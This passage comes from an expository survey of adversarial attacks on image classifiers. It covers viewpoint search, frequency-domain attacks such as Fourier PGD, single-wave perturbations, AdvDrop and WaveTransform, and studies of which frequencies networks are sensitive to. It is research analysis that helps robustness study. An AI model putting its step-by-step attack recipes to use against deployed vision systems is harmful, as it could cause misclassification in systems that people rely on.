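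Random angles cause errors about half the time, while the search finds a bad angle for nearly every object. Without the entropy term, success on the original 3D models fell to 87% for ResNet-50 and 77% for the transformer, so searching for a region makes the result less dependent on the NeRF's flaws.

The attack also worked on real objects filmed with a phone. Dong and colleagues filmed eight objects from around the viewpoints that ViewFool had chosen and classified 100 frames of each. ResNet-50 was wrong in at least 81% of frames for seven of the objects, and misclassified a school bus as a harmonica. It classified an orange, which looks much the same from any side, correctly in every frame. Alcorn and colleagues had also found far fewer errors on ball-shaped objects.

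It is less certain that people would name all these pictures correctly. Dong and colleagues describe them as natural and recognisable, but a bus seen from an odd enough angle looks like a long box with a row of openings. The success rates include such pictures along with those that anyone would recognise at once.

Dong and colleagues used the viewpoints they found by attacking ResNet-50 to build ImageNet-V, a test set of 10,000 images. Most of the 40 classifiers they tested scored 70% to 80% on ordinary views of the same objects, but the best score on ImageNet-V was 49.9%, from a large vision transformer first trained to fill in hidden parts of images. Adversarial training against noise did not help much. Because the images were selected to fool ResNet-50, the other models' scores measure how well the attack transfers, and a search aimed at each model would probably have lowered them.

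Ruan (2023) argues in *Towards Viewpoint Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* that a single bell curve can cover only one of the many peaks in the loss, and that ViewFool is too slow to use during training. The paper proposes a method for training the classifier on adversarial viewpoints.

All of these classifiers date from 2022 or earlier, and the 2026 evidence on viewpoint is indirect. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) asked vision-language models to judge how far a task had progressed by comparing a picture with a demonstration. Most models, especially the small and medium-sized ones, did substantially worse when the two viewpoints differed. *PoseBench* (2026) found that the internal features of large image encoders carry information about an object's pose, and that the amount doesn't rise steadily with model size. Neither result measures how often current models misname objects seen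 from unusual angles, since an encoder's features can encode that a bus is upside down and still support the right label.

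## How does an attack work in the frequency domain?

A frequency-domain attack represents noise as a sum of waves and then restricts, weights or rounds the strengths of those waves. This representation alone gives the attacker no new noise patterns, because every set of wave strengths corresponds to a pattern of ordinary pixel changes.

### Why the transform alone changes nothing

Let D be the matrix that computes the DCT, so that noise δ has the coefficients c = Dδ. The DCT is orthonormal, which means that its transpose undoes it: DᵀD = I. Therefore

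‖c‖² = (Dδ)ᵀ(Dδ) = δᵀDᵀDδ = ‖δ‖²,

and an L2 budget allows the same noise in either description. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, the gradient with respect to the coefficients is Dg. One L2 step of PGD on the coefficients gives

c + α · Dg/‖Dg‖ = D( δ + α · g/‖g‖ ).

The right-hand side is the DCT of the ordinary pixel step. The projection also has the same effect in both attacks, because it only shrinks the noise to length ε. The pixel and DCT attacks therefore produce the same image after any number of rounds. The same holds for orthonormal versions of the Fourier and wavelet transforms.

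An attack in the frequency domain differs from PGD only if it masks some coefficients, limits them unequally or measures them with another norm. To see the effect of the norm, suppose the gradient is 3 at one pixel and 1 at its neighbour. An L-infinity step uses only the signs of the gradient, so it raises both pixels equally. The Haar transform, the simplest wavelet transform, replaces the pair by its sum and its difference, each divided by √2, so the gradient becomes 2.83 and 1.41. A sign step now raises the sum and the difference equally, which raises the first pixel and leaves the second unchanged.

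### Keeping one band

A band-limited attack allows noise only in chosen frequencies. Each round of the L2 version has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient g with respect to the pixels and transform it to Dg.
2. Multiply by a mask M, which is 1 for the coefficients to keep and 0 for the others.
3. Transform back and move the noise a distance α in the direction DᵀMDg.
4. If the noise is longer than ε, scale it down.

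If the gradient of the loss over an 8 × 8 block is 1 at every pixel in the left half and 0 at every pixel in the right half, each row of the gradient is the edge 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. Since all eight rows are equal, only the waves that are constant down each column can have nonzero coefficients. Their coefficients for k = 0 to 7 are 4.00, 3.62, 0, −1.27, 0, 0.85, 0 and −0.72.

For small steps, the loss rises by ε times the length of the gradient that remains after masking. The full gradient has length 5.66, so a budget of 0.5 raises the loss by 2.83. Keeping only the two slowest waves reduces the length to 5.40 and the increase to 2.70, while keeping only the faster waves reduces them to 1.69 and 0.85. The slow waves retain 95% of the attack's strength here and the faster waves retain 30%, but the faster waves would retain more if the gradient alternated from pixel to pixel.

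A frequency mask limits the attack to a subset of the possible noise patterns, so at the same pixel budget, the best attack within one band cannot be stronger than the best attack across all bands. Attackers still use masks because noise in some bands is harder to see, a black-box search over fewer coefficients can need fewer queries, and restricted noise sometimes transfers better to other models.

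An L-infinity budget, which limits how much each pixel can change, complicates step 4. Scaling down the whole pattern keeps it in its frequency band, but clipping each pixel separately flattens the peaks and adds higher frequencies, much as ReLU does inside a network.

SmoothFool, a variant of DeepFool, uses a blur instead of the hard mask. It passes each step through a low-pass filter, then lengthens the step until it reaches the estimated boundary. With the pixel gradient of 3 and 1 from above, DeepFool needs noise of length 0.32 to lower a margin of 1 to zero. Full smoothing, which moves both pixels equally, needs 0.35. The smoothed noise is always at least as long as DeepFool's because the shortest path to a flat boundary runs directly against the gradient.

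### Fourier PGD

Many frequency-domain attacks put the mask somewhere else. In the recipe as Kouni and colleagues write it, the attacker computes

g = ∇ L( D⁻¹ mask( D(x + δ) ), y )

and then takes the usual PGD step. The transform D may be Fourier, cosine or wavelet, and with the Fourier transform the method is Fourier PGD. Here the mask filters the whole attacked image and not just the noise. The network sees a filtered picture while the attacker computes the gradient, but the finished adversarial example is the unfiltered x + δ. If the mask removes high frequencies, the gradient describes how to fool the network on a blurred photograph, which may not be the best way to fool it on the sharp one.

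Under an L-infinity budget, the noise also contains frequencies outside the chosen band. Suppose the masked gradient of a row is the slowest cosine, with values 0.98, 0.83, 0.56 and 0.20, followed by their negatives in reverse order. Taking the signs gives four +1s and then four −1s, which form a sharp edge. About 18% of the edge's squared length lies in faster waves that the mask had removed. The mask in such an attack therefore favors the chosen band but doesn't strictly confine the noise to it, and only the pixel budget is a hard limit.

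The mask can be a fixed set of zeros and ones, a random pattern or a nonlinear rule. Random masks are mainly used to make the noise transfer. With the Fourier transform, a fixed mask has to treat each wave k and its mirror image N − k the same way, or the inverse transform returns complex numbers instead of pixel values.

### One wave for every image

A universal perturbation is a single noise pattern that fools a network on many different images. Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, made one out of a single wave. Their single Fourier attack adds to the pixel at row m and column n an amount proportional to

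cos( 2π(um + vn)/N + π/4 ),

the same in all three colour channels. An L-infinity budget limits the pixels, and the attacker chooses only u and v, the number of cycles down and across the image.

We can expect a single wave to work because convolution does not mix frequencies. For example, if a filter subtracts from each pixel its left neighbour, on a row of N pixels that wraps around, a wave with k cycles comes out as the same wave, shifted and multiplied by 2 sin(πk/N). In a row of eight pixels, this factor is 0.77 for one cycle, 1.41 for two and 2 for four. Applying the filter twice squares the factors, giving 0.59, 2 and 4. More layers widen the gap between frequencies, so for a given L2 length, the input that the stack amplifies most is a single wave.

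Tsuzuku and Sato prove this for stacks of convolutions with many channels, where the wave's strength may differ between channels. The result still holds with batch normalisation and skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. With subsampling, aliasing merges several waves into one, so the most sensitive direction is a mixture of those waves. The proof does not hold for networks with ReLU, so the claim about real networks is based on experiments.

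The experiments mostly support this claim. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, many single waves each changed a large share of predictions, while shifting one pixel by the full range from black to white changed almost none. On most datasets, a network without convolutions, in which every unit takes input from all the pixels, was not similarly vulnerable at any frequency.

To find a good wave, the attacker adds each candidate to a batch of images and counts how many labels change, which requires no gradients or scores. A 32 × 32 image has 1,024 candidates, about half of which are shifted copies of the others. Neighbouring frequencies have similar effects because small filters can't separate them, so a search that uses the results of earlier queries should need far fewer queries than testing every candidate.

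On ImageNet, Tsuzuku and Sato used the same wave for all images and all four networks. The table gives the fooling rate, which is the share of images whose prediction changes, including images the network had already misclassified.

| Noise | L-infinity budget | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10/255 | 8.2% | 8.5% | 11.5% | 9.5% |
| Single wave | 10/255 | 34.6% | 38.7% | 49.7% | 36.8% |
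| Signs of the wave | 10/255 | 44.1% | 40.1% | 53.3% | 39.5% |
| Published universal perturbation | 10/255 | 45.5% | 49.7% | 64.8% | 56.0% |
| Single wave | 20/255 | 62.3% | 68.5% | 76.3% | 63.5% |

Taking the signs of a smooth wave helps at 10/255 because the wave reaches the pixel limit only at its peaks and troughs, so its L2 norm is about 71% of the maximum that limit allows. The sign pattern reaches the maximum by changing every pixel by the full 10/255.

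The published perturbations in the fourth row look weaker than they are because they were computed on other networks, none of which was a ResNet-50 or a DenseNet. In *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks*, Deng and Karam (2020) computed a universal perturbation on the same ResNet-50 they attacked, and it reached 84.2% at the same nominal budget. A single wave is less than half as effective, but finding it requires only labels.

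For the smaller datasets, Tsuzuku and Sato picked a wave for each network. At 10/255, the fooling rate was 51% to 82% on CIFAR-10 and 72% to 96% on CIFAR-100. On MNIST, even 30/255 had almost no effect on three of the four networks. Tsuzuku and Sato did not measure image quality and relied on their impression that the waves would not change how a person classified the images.

Procedural noise requires no gradients either. Graphics programs use it to draw clouds, wood and marble from a formula with a few settings. Perlin noise, for example, places a random slope at each corner of a coarse grid, interpolates between the corners, and adds finer copies of the result at lower strength. The grid spacing sets the main frequency, and the number of copies sets the amount of fine detail. Co and colleagues (2019) used such patterns as adversarial noise. The attacker adjusts these settings instead of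 one value per pixel, and the budget again limits changes to pixels.

### A separate limit for each frequency

Deng and Karam moved the budget itself into the frequency domain. They divide the noise into 8 × 8 blocks, compute the DCT of each, and limit every coefficient separately:

|c(k₁, k₂)| ≤ t(k₁, k₂).

Deng and Karam set the limits at twice the just-noticeable change, based on a model of how visible each wave is on a screen 60 centimetres away. On a brightness scale of 0 to 255, the coefficient for the block's average may change by up to 34.6, those for the most visible waves by up to 6.3, and the one for the fastest wave in both directions by up to 68.8. In pixels, these limits allow changes of at most 4.3, 1.5 and 16.5 brightness levels, respectively.

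The search uses the usual method for universal perturbations. It goes through 10,000 training images, uses DeepFool to find the extra noise needed to fool the classifier on each one, adds it to the running total, and reduces any coefficient that exceeds its limit. Setting some limits to zero confines the noise to a frequency band. Deng and Karam call a coefficient low-frequency if k₁ + k₂ is at most 3, and high-frequency if it is at least 11. The table compares fooling rates on ImageNet with those of an ordinary universal perturbation that changes each pixel by at most 10 brightness levels.

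| Noise | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel limit of 10 | 84.8% | 84.2% | 77.0% | 69.4% | 55.1% |
| Middle frequencies | 86.4% | 84.9% | 83.1% | 72.8% | 60.9% |
| Middle and high | 90.1% | 91.7% | 90.2% | 82.3% | 71.3% |
| All frequencies | 93.5% | 93.6% | 92.7% | 85.8% | 82.7% |

Based on example images, Deng and Karam describe the noise in the middle and high frequencies as nearly imperceptible. They describe the noise in all frequencies as about as visible as the ordinary kind.

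The limits in these rows allow very different amounts of noise. If every coefficient reached its limit, the root-mean-square change per pixel would be 23.5 brightness levels when the attack uses all frequencies and 13.7 when it uses only the middle ones, while the pixel limit caps it at 10. The actual noise is smaller because many of the high-frequency coefficients stay well below their limits. Still, the higher fooling rates may come largely from allowing more noise where people are less likely to see it, so they aren't evidence that the noise is more effective for its size.

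### Rounding away detail

*AdvDrop* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2021) fools a classifier by removing information from the image. It uses quantisation, a step in JPEG compression. JPEG divides each DCT coefficient of an 8 × 8 block by a step size from a table, rounds the result to a whole number, and multiplies it by the step size when the picture is opened. Large steps leave few possible values and round small coefficients to zero. AdvDrop searches for a table of step sizes that makes the classifier misclassify the image.

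Consider a block with a faint vertical edge, where the four left-hand columns have brightness 130 and the four right-hand ones 120. Only five coefficients are not zero. With a step of 20 for all of them, quantisation gives:

| Wave along the row | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 1000 | 36.2 | −12.7 | 8.5 | −7.2 |
| Divided by 20 | 50 | 1.81 | −0.64 | 0.43 | −0.36 |
| Rounded | 50 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
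| Multiplied by 20 | 1000 | 40 | −20 | 0 | 0 |

Transforming back turns each row into 129.0, 131.6, 132.4, 128.3, 121.7, 117.6, 118.4, 121.0. No pixel changes by more than 2.4 levels, but the jump at the edge shrinks from 10 levels to 6.7. The two fastest waves are gone, but the two slower ones have grown, so "dropping" information doesn't mean every coefficient gets smaller.

The attacker can choose the step size to make a coefficient larger or smaller. The coefficient of 8.5 becomes 10 with a step of 10, 16 with a step of 16, and 0 with a step of 20. If strengthening this wave lowers the classifier's margin, a step of 16 lowers it the most of the three. If weakening the wave lowers the margin, a step of 20 does. Rounding changes a coefficient by at most half a step, so a cap on the step sizes limits the change in each coefficient but doesn't directly limit the change in each pixel.

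Two things make the search harder than it looks from this block. JPEG applies the same table to every block of a colour channel, 784 of them in a 224 × 224 image, so a step in the table has to do more harm than good across all of them. Rounding also has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, because its output is constant between jumps, so a gradient search needs a smooth substitute for it.

AdvDrop succeeds on nearly every image when the network has no defence. *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* (Luo, Lin et al., 2022) reports success rates of 99.9% on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-20 and 99.8% on an ImageNet ResNet-50. The largest pixel changes were 0.07 on CIFAR-10 and 0.06 on ImageNet, about twice what a budget of 8/255 allows.

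*Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via Invertible Neural Networks* (2022), a later paper on a competing attack, credits AdvDrop with greater resistance to defences that remove noise, which is plausible because AdvDrop mostly removes detail. The paper also considers it a weakness that the altered image contains less information than the original, which limits how confident the classifier can become in the wrong label.

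### Wavelets: changing detail in one place

A Fourier coefficient affects the whole image and a DCT coefficient affects its block of 64 pixels. A Haar wavelet coefficient affects only four. For a 2 × 2 square with the values a and b above c and d, the transform computes

A 2 × 2 block of pixels with rows (a, b) and (c, d) has the frequency coefficients (a + b + c + d)/2, (a − b + c − d)/2, (a + b − c − d)/2 and (a − b − c + d)/2.

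The first number is the low-frequency part, and the others measure differences across, down and along the diagonals. Over the whole image, these numbers form four sub-bands, LL for the low-frequency part and LH, HL and HH for the differences. Raising one diagonal coefficient by 0.02 changes four pixels by 0.01 each and no others. An attacker can therefore add fine noise to foliage and none to the sky above it.

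*WaveTransform* (Anshumaan, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) runs PGD on these coefficients. The attack first adds random noise to the pixels and splits the result into sub-bands. It then moves every coefficient in the chosen sub-bands by 0.05 according to the sign of its gradient, transforms the coefficients back to pixels, and clips each pixel to within 8/255 of the original. It repeats this until the label changes, for up to 20 rounds, with up to 20 fresh starts. The table shows the accuracy after the attack for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing pictures.

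| Sub-bands changed | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 87.9% |
| LL | 3.1% | 59.0% |
| LH | 7.1% | 78.5% |
| HL | 6.6% | 72.7% |
| HH | 13.8% | 80.6% |
| LH, HL and HH | 1.0% | 70.0% |
| All four | 0.2% | 58.4% |

Noise optimised in any one sub-band is enough to defeat the CIFAR-10 network. However, the single-band results do not completely isolate the effect of each sub-band, because the initial random noise occupies all four.

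Ordinary PGD with about the same pixel budget does slightly better than WaveTransform. It reduces accuracy to 0.06% on CIFAR-10 and 0.01% on ImageNet, while WaveTransform reduces it to 0.16% and 0.05%. This is expected, since both attacks search the same set of pixel changes and PGD has little room left to improve. Anshumaan and colleagues also computed an image quality index with a maximum of 100, but all the attacks they compared averaged more than 99, so the index doesn't distinguish between them.

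Luo and colleagues used wavelets to keep noise out of the low frequencies. Their attack, SSAH, has no fixed budget. It minimises

λ · ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₁ + max( 0, s(x′, x) − s(x′, z) ),

where x′ is the altered image and φ rebuilds an image from its LL sub-band alone. The first term therefore adds up the low-frequency changes. In the second term, s is the cosine similarity between the features that the network computes for two images, and z is whichever other image in the batch resembles x′ least. If x′ has a similarity of 0.9 to its original and 0.1 to z, the term is 0.8, and it reaches zero when the two are equal. (The full version also weights the two similarities.) The attack never uses the network's list of labels, so it can be aimed at pictures of things that are not on the list.

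High-frequency noise stays small because the second term becomes zero once the features have moved far enough, although nothing in this sum limits the noise directly. The table gives results for an ImageNet ResNet-50. FID compares the features that an Inception network computes for the original and altered images, and lower values mean the two sets are more alike.

| Attack | Success rate | Largest pixel change | FID | Low-frequency change |
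|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.98% | 0.03 | 45.5 | 17.41 |
| AdvDrop | 99.76% | 0.06 | 11.3 | 5.67 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 99.27% | 0.04 | 12.1 | 0.67 |
| SSAH without the low-frequency term | 98.56% | 0.01 | 4.6 | 1.05 |
| SSAH | 98.01% | 0.01 | 3.9 | 0.06 |

The low-frequency term cuts the low-frequency change to about a seventeenth of its size while lowering the success rate by only half a percentage point. The comparison with the other attacks is less informative because both may add more noise than they need to change the label. PGD uses its whole budget of 8/255 even when a smaller change would be enough, and Luo and colleagues set Carlini and Wagner's attack to continue until the wrong label led by a wide margin.

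The L2 figures are doubtful as well. Luo and colleagues report an L2 norm of 54.97 for PGD on ImageNet, but noise of at most 8/255 per pixel value on a 224 × 224 image cannot have an L2 norm above 12.2, so they probably report squared norms. By that measure, Carlini and Wagner's attack (1.51) made smaller changes on ImageNet than their own attack, SSAH (1.81), although they claim the smallest norm for SSAH.

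Success rates on undefended networks are close to 100%, so they are a poor measure of how strong these attacks are. Both research groups also attacked an adversarially trained wide ResNet for CIFAR-10, apparently the same one, which classifies 84.9% of unmodified images correctly. With pixel changes limited to 8/255, its accuracy was 84.4% under AdvDrop, about 79% under SSAH and 62.7% under WaveTransform.

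## Which frequencies are classifiers most sensitive to?

An attacker who restricts noise to one frequency band needs to know which band causes the most errors, but published experiments seem to conflict. Some researchers trace the errors of standard networks to high frequencies, which people barely see. Others find that low-frequency noise works best, especially against defended networks. Differences in the networks and images each group tested, and in what each group called "low", explain much of the conflict.

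### Correct labels from nearly invisible detail

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, used a Fourier transform to split CIFAR-10 photographs into low-frequency and high-frequency components. The cutoff was 12 cycles, and a 32-pixel row can hold at most 16. The low-frequency component looks almost the same as the original photograph, and the high-frequency component is barely visible. Yet for some test images, a ResNet-18 labelled the high-frequency component correctly and the low-frequency component wrongly.

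If removing an image's high frequencies changes the network's answer but not a person's, the low-frequency image that remains is an adversarial example. The network therefore can't be robust on the original image under any perturbation budget large enough to allow that removal. This argument is sound, but the removal may exceed the usual budgets, and the paper's eight examples don't show how common such images are.

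In another experiment, one network was trained only on the low frequencies of images and another only on the high frequencies. On ordinary photographs, the first classified 75.2% correctly and the second 10.0%, which is the chance rate for ten classes. The test is harder for the second network because ordinary photographs contain strong low frequencies that were absent from its training images.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, avoided this mismatch by filtering the training and test images in the same way. An ImageNet network reached 50% accuracy on images filtered to leave only high-frequency detail that was nearly invisible, and over 30% on images filtered to leave little more than low-frequency blobs of colour. Both ends of the spectrum therefore contain information about the label, and ordinary training does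 not discourage a network from using either.

### Adding one wave at a time

Yin and colleagues measured sensitivity with a Fourier heat map. For an image X, they compute

X + r · v · U(i, j),

where U(i, j) is a single wave with i cycles down the image and j across it, scaled to an L2 norm of 1. The number v sets the size of the wave, and r is +1 or −1 at random. They add the same wave to many test images, record the error rate, and plot it as a colour at the point (i, j). Repeating this for every wave gives a map with slow waves in the centre and fast ones towards the edges.

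In a row of eight pixels with v = 0.4, the one-cycle wave has the values 0.20, 0.14, 0, −0.14, −0.20 and so on. The four-cycle wave alternates between 0.14 and −0.14. Both have a length of 0.4, so any difference in error rate between them is due to frequency, not the amount of noise.

For CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues set v to 4, eight times the usual L2 budget. Waves of that size are easy to see, and the method doesn't adapt them to the image, so the map shows average sensitivity rather than the worst case. A standard network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and training on random noise both made the network far more robust to high-frequency waves and somewhat less robust to those with the lowest frequencies. When the researchers added random noise only at the very lowest frequencies, the standard network had less than half the error rate of either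 of the other two.

Ordinary image corruptions gave similar results. Fog mostly changes low frequencies, and adversarial training lowered accuracy on foggy CIFAR-10 images from 90.0% to 72.6%. It raised accuracy from 70.4% to 81.8% on images with speckle noise, which has much more high-frequency content.

Frequency content doesn't fully predict robustness, however. Yin and colleagues made random noise with the same average strength as fog at each frequency, and trained a network on it. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suspect that networks can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because photographs are strongest at low frequencies.

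They also found that PGD's noise was spread about evenly over all frequencies against a standard network, but was mostly low-frequency against an adversarially trained one. Evenly spread noise counts as high-frequency only compared with photographs, whose energy is mostly at low frequencies. Since the standard network is vulnerable at almost every frequency, an attacker who can't use high frequencies can use lower ones.

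A test by Wang, Wu and colleagues supports this. They smoothed the filters in a standard network's first layer to make it respond less to high frequencies. Accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.03 rose only from 0.3% to 8.6%, while accuracy on unmodified images fell from 85.6% to 63.1%.

### Two weak arguments for high frequencies

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN*, argue that attacks target middle and high frequencies. They ran four attacks on 200 CIFAR-10 images and divided the change in each DCT coefficient by the coefficient's original value. The relative changes were largest at middle and high frequencies. But this measure is biased towards high frequencies, because photographs have small coefficients there. For example, a change of 0.1 is 1% of a coefficient of 10 but 200% of a coefficient of 0.05.

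They also offer a proof that low-frequency changes cost the attacker more. It shows that the summed absolute change in the pixels is at least as large as the change in X₀, the Fourier weight of the constant wave. The same bound holds for every other wave:

|Xₖ − X′ₖ| = |Σ (xₙ − x′ₙ) · e^(−2πikn/N)| ≤ Σ |xₙ − x′ₙ|,

because each exponential has magnitude 1. The proof therefore gives an attacker no reason to prefer high frequencies.

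### Slow noise against defended networks

*On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019) examines why low-frequency noise had worked well in several earlier attacks. Low frequencies might be especially harmful, or the attacks might have benefited only from searching over fewer components. To separate these explanations, the paper compares four DCT masks that each keep the same number of components.

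For a 299 × 299 ImageNet picture, each colour channel has 89,401 components. In one of the main settings, every mask keeps about 16,400 of them, or 18%:

- The low mask keeps the slowest 128 × 128.
- The high mask keeps roughly the last 29 rows and columns, which contain the fastest waves.
- The middle mask removes equal numbers of slow and fast components.
- The random mask keeps randomly chosen rows and columns, with results averaged over three draws.

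The masks filter the noise but not the photograph. Sharma and colleagues optimised the noise with a version of PGD that carries over part of the gradient from earlier iterations. They used 1,000 test images and limited the noise to 16/255 for untargeted attacks and 32/255 for targeted ones.

The attacks were tested on a standard network, NASNet, and on an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet. The adversarially trained network was also tested with preprocessing steps from the four best defences in a 2017 competition: a trained denoiser; random resizing and padding; a combination of shear, shift, zoom and rotation; and a filter that replaced each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood.

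The low mask beat the other three masks in every setting, so the smaller search does not explain its success. Its advantage over unmasked noise depended on the target:

| Target | Attack | Low-frequency noise compared with unmasked noise |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | White-box | Weaker |
| Adversarially trained network | White-box, untargeted, one round | Stronger |
| Adversarially trained network | White-box, untargeted, ten rounds | About equal |
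| Adversarially trained network | White-box, targeted, ten rounds | Stronger |
| The same network behind the four defences | Built without the preprocessing step | Much stronger |

A frequency mask only limits the noise an attacker can use, so low-frequency noise can do more damage than unmasked noise at the same pixel budget only when the unmasked search misses the best noise. This can happen because one round of search is often too few, or because the attacker leaves out the preprocessing step and so uses the gradient of a different system from the one under attack. The advantage in the table therefore partly reflects how easily the attacker finds a harmful pattern.

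The trained denoiser that had won the competition gave no more protection against low-frequency noise than the network behind it gave alone. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the defended networks were about as vulnerable to this noise as the standard one. They leave open whether low-frequency noise is inherently harder to defend against or whether adversarial training rarely produces examples of it to learn from.

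At a budget of 16/255, noise restricted to low frequencies was visible, while unmasked noise was hard to notice. A person would still have given the picture the same label, but an attacker who has to avoid notice would need a smaller budget at low frequencies. Sharma and colleagues did not test whether low-frequency noise would keep its advantage over unmasked noise if both were equally visible.

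### "Low" covers different ranges

Part of the disagreement arises because studies use "low" for different frequency ranges. The table lists the ranges from three experiments, converted to cycles across the image along one axis.

| Experiment | Image width (pixels) | Range | Fastest possible wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Wu and colleagues, slow part | 32 | Up to 12 cycles | 16 cycles |
| Sharma and colleagues, low mask | 299 | Up to 64 cycles | 149 cycles |
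| Yin and colleagues, whole ImageNet heat map | 224 | Up to 31 cycles | 112 cycles |

The published ImageNet heat map shows only the centre of the spectrum. Yin and colleagues report that a standard ImageNet network is highly sensitive to all but the lowest-frequency waves on this map. Sharma and colleagues' low mask would let through every wave on the map, including the harmful ones. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, Wang, Wu and colleagues call waves "high" only if they are close to the highest frequency the pixel grid can represent.

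### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet give different answers

Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, argue that the most harmful frequencies depend on the dataset. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and also tested ImageNet networks. They then ran PGD on each of the 64 DCT frequencies of an 8 × 8 block, one at a time.

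High-frequency attacks worked better than low-frequency ones against the standard CIFAR-10 network, but low-frequency attacks worked better after adversarial training. On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, adversarial training made the network more robust at all frequencies but left the pattern across frequencies roughly the same. The gradients on these two datasets were already concentrated in the low and middle frequencies, and became more so after adversarial training.

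The claim that adversarial training shifts a network's reliance from high to low frequencies fits CIFAR-10 better than ImageNet. Wang, Yang and colleagues supported this claim by removing one frequency at a time and recording how the network's score changed. When Maiya and colleagues repeated the test, they found that standard networks already depended mostly on low frequencies on the larger datasets.

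An experiment by Maiya and colleagues helps explain the difference. They randomly removed frequencies from the training images and tested the networks on complete images. When they removed 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies, accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Removing most of the highest quarter had little effect except on CIFAR-10. ImageNet networks seem to depend much more on low frequencies, so an attacker has more to gain by changing them.

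Image size could explain this, because an 8 × 8 block covers a quarter of the width of a CIFAR-10 image but only a twenty-eighth of the width of a 224-pixel image. The same DCT frequency then corresponds to a large part of an object in one dataset and a patch of fur in the other. Maiya and colleagues tested this by shrinking the ImageNet and TinyImageNet images before training, and report similar behaviour. The content of the images or the set of labels probably matters as well.

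The dataset explanation fits Sharma and colleagues' ImageNet results, where slow noise beat fast noise even on the standard network. Their CIFAR-10 results look less consistent at first. They attacked an adversarially trained network at 8/255 and found that restricting the noise to low frequencies only weakened it:

| Components kept | Share of all components | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
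| 32 × 32 | All | 54.6% |
| 16 × 16 | 1/4 | 46.4% |
| 8 × 8 | 1/16 | 37.0% |
| 4 × 4 | 1/64 | 26.5% |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that low-frequency noise causes special problems only on large photographs. But the attack success rates appear to include the 12.9% of images that the network already got wrong. Subtracting those leaves 41.7 percentage points for the full attack and 24.1, more than half the effect, for the lowest-frequency sixteenth of the components. These figures can't show which band is most harmful, because they don't include an equally small set of high-frequency components for comparison. Maiya and colleagues make that comparison with single-frequency attacks, and their results suggest that low frequencies are more harmful to this kind of network.

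### A finer division of the spectrum

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency*, propose that attack noise concentrates in neither the lowest nor the highest frequency band. They split images with wavelet packets. Each split separates the lower half of the frequencies, labelled a, from the upper half, labelled d, and keeps every second value of each. Three splits give eight bands, with labels such as aaa and dad. The researchers then computed each band's cosine similarity between the original and attacked images, where 1 means the band's pattern hasn't changed.

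The similarity was lowest in the band daa. Zhang and colleagues describe this band as the high-frequency part of a low band in their abstract, and as the low-frequency part of a high band in their conclusion. The second description fits the usual order of the labels, but aliasing makes it misleading. Keeping every second value of the high-frequency half turns its highest frequencies into low ones, so the next split puts them in the low-frequency half. If the letters follow the order of the splits, daa contains the highest frequencies in the image.

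Arranging the bands by their true frequency, from slowest to fastest, gives these average similarities:

| aaa | aad | add | ada | dda | ddd | dad | daa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

The similarity falls at every step, which strongly supports this reading. If it is correct, the apparent concentration in an intermediate band comes from the labelling. Cosine similarity also depends on how strong the noise is relative to the photograph in each band, so evenly spread noise would produce a similar decline.

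Noise stands out most at high frequencies, but this doesn't settle which band is most harmful. Zhang and colleagues' own attack, a black-box search over wavelet coefficients, did more damage at low frequencies. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, changing only the lowest-frequency band, aaa, succeeded on 95.5% of images. Changing each of the two bands with the lowest similarity separately succeeded on 64% and 82%.

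### The frequencies people use

In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) measured which frequencies people and networks need to recognise objects. They had 14 people and 76 networks sort greyscale, low-contrast ImageNet pictures into 16 categories. Each picture contained random noise in a frequency band one octave wide, whose upper limit was twice its lower one. For each band, they found how much noise reduced accuracy to 50%. They then fitted a bell curve to the results and took its width at half height as the width of the band used for recognition.

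People used a band one octave wide, from roughly 28 to 56 cycles per image. The narrowest network band was 2.30 octaves wide and belonged to a vision transformer. Its upper limit was about five times its lower one. The widest was 5.98 octaves and belonged to an adversarially trained ResNet-50, whose upper limit was about 63 times its lower one. Subramanian and colleagues summarise the networks' bands as two to four times as wide as the human one, although the widest is nearly six times as wide.

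The networks were therefore sensitive to noise at lower and higher frequencies that hardly affected people. This helps explain why an attacker can fool a network without changing what a person recognises. However, the test used random noise, so the results don't show how much harm optimised noise would do in each band.

Adversarial training made the bands wider. This can be consistent with the heat maps, where it made networks less sensitive to high-frequency waves but more sensitive to the lowest-frequency ones. Some of the extra sensitivity may also come from low contrast rather than from the noise, since the test images had only 20% of their original contrast and Yin and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks do worse on low-contrast images.

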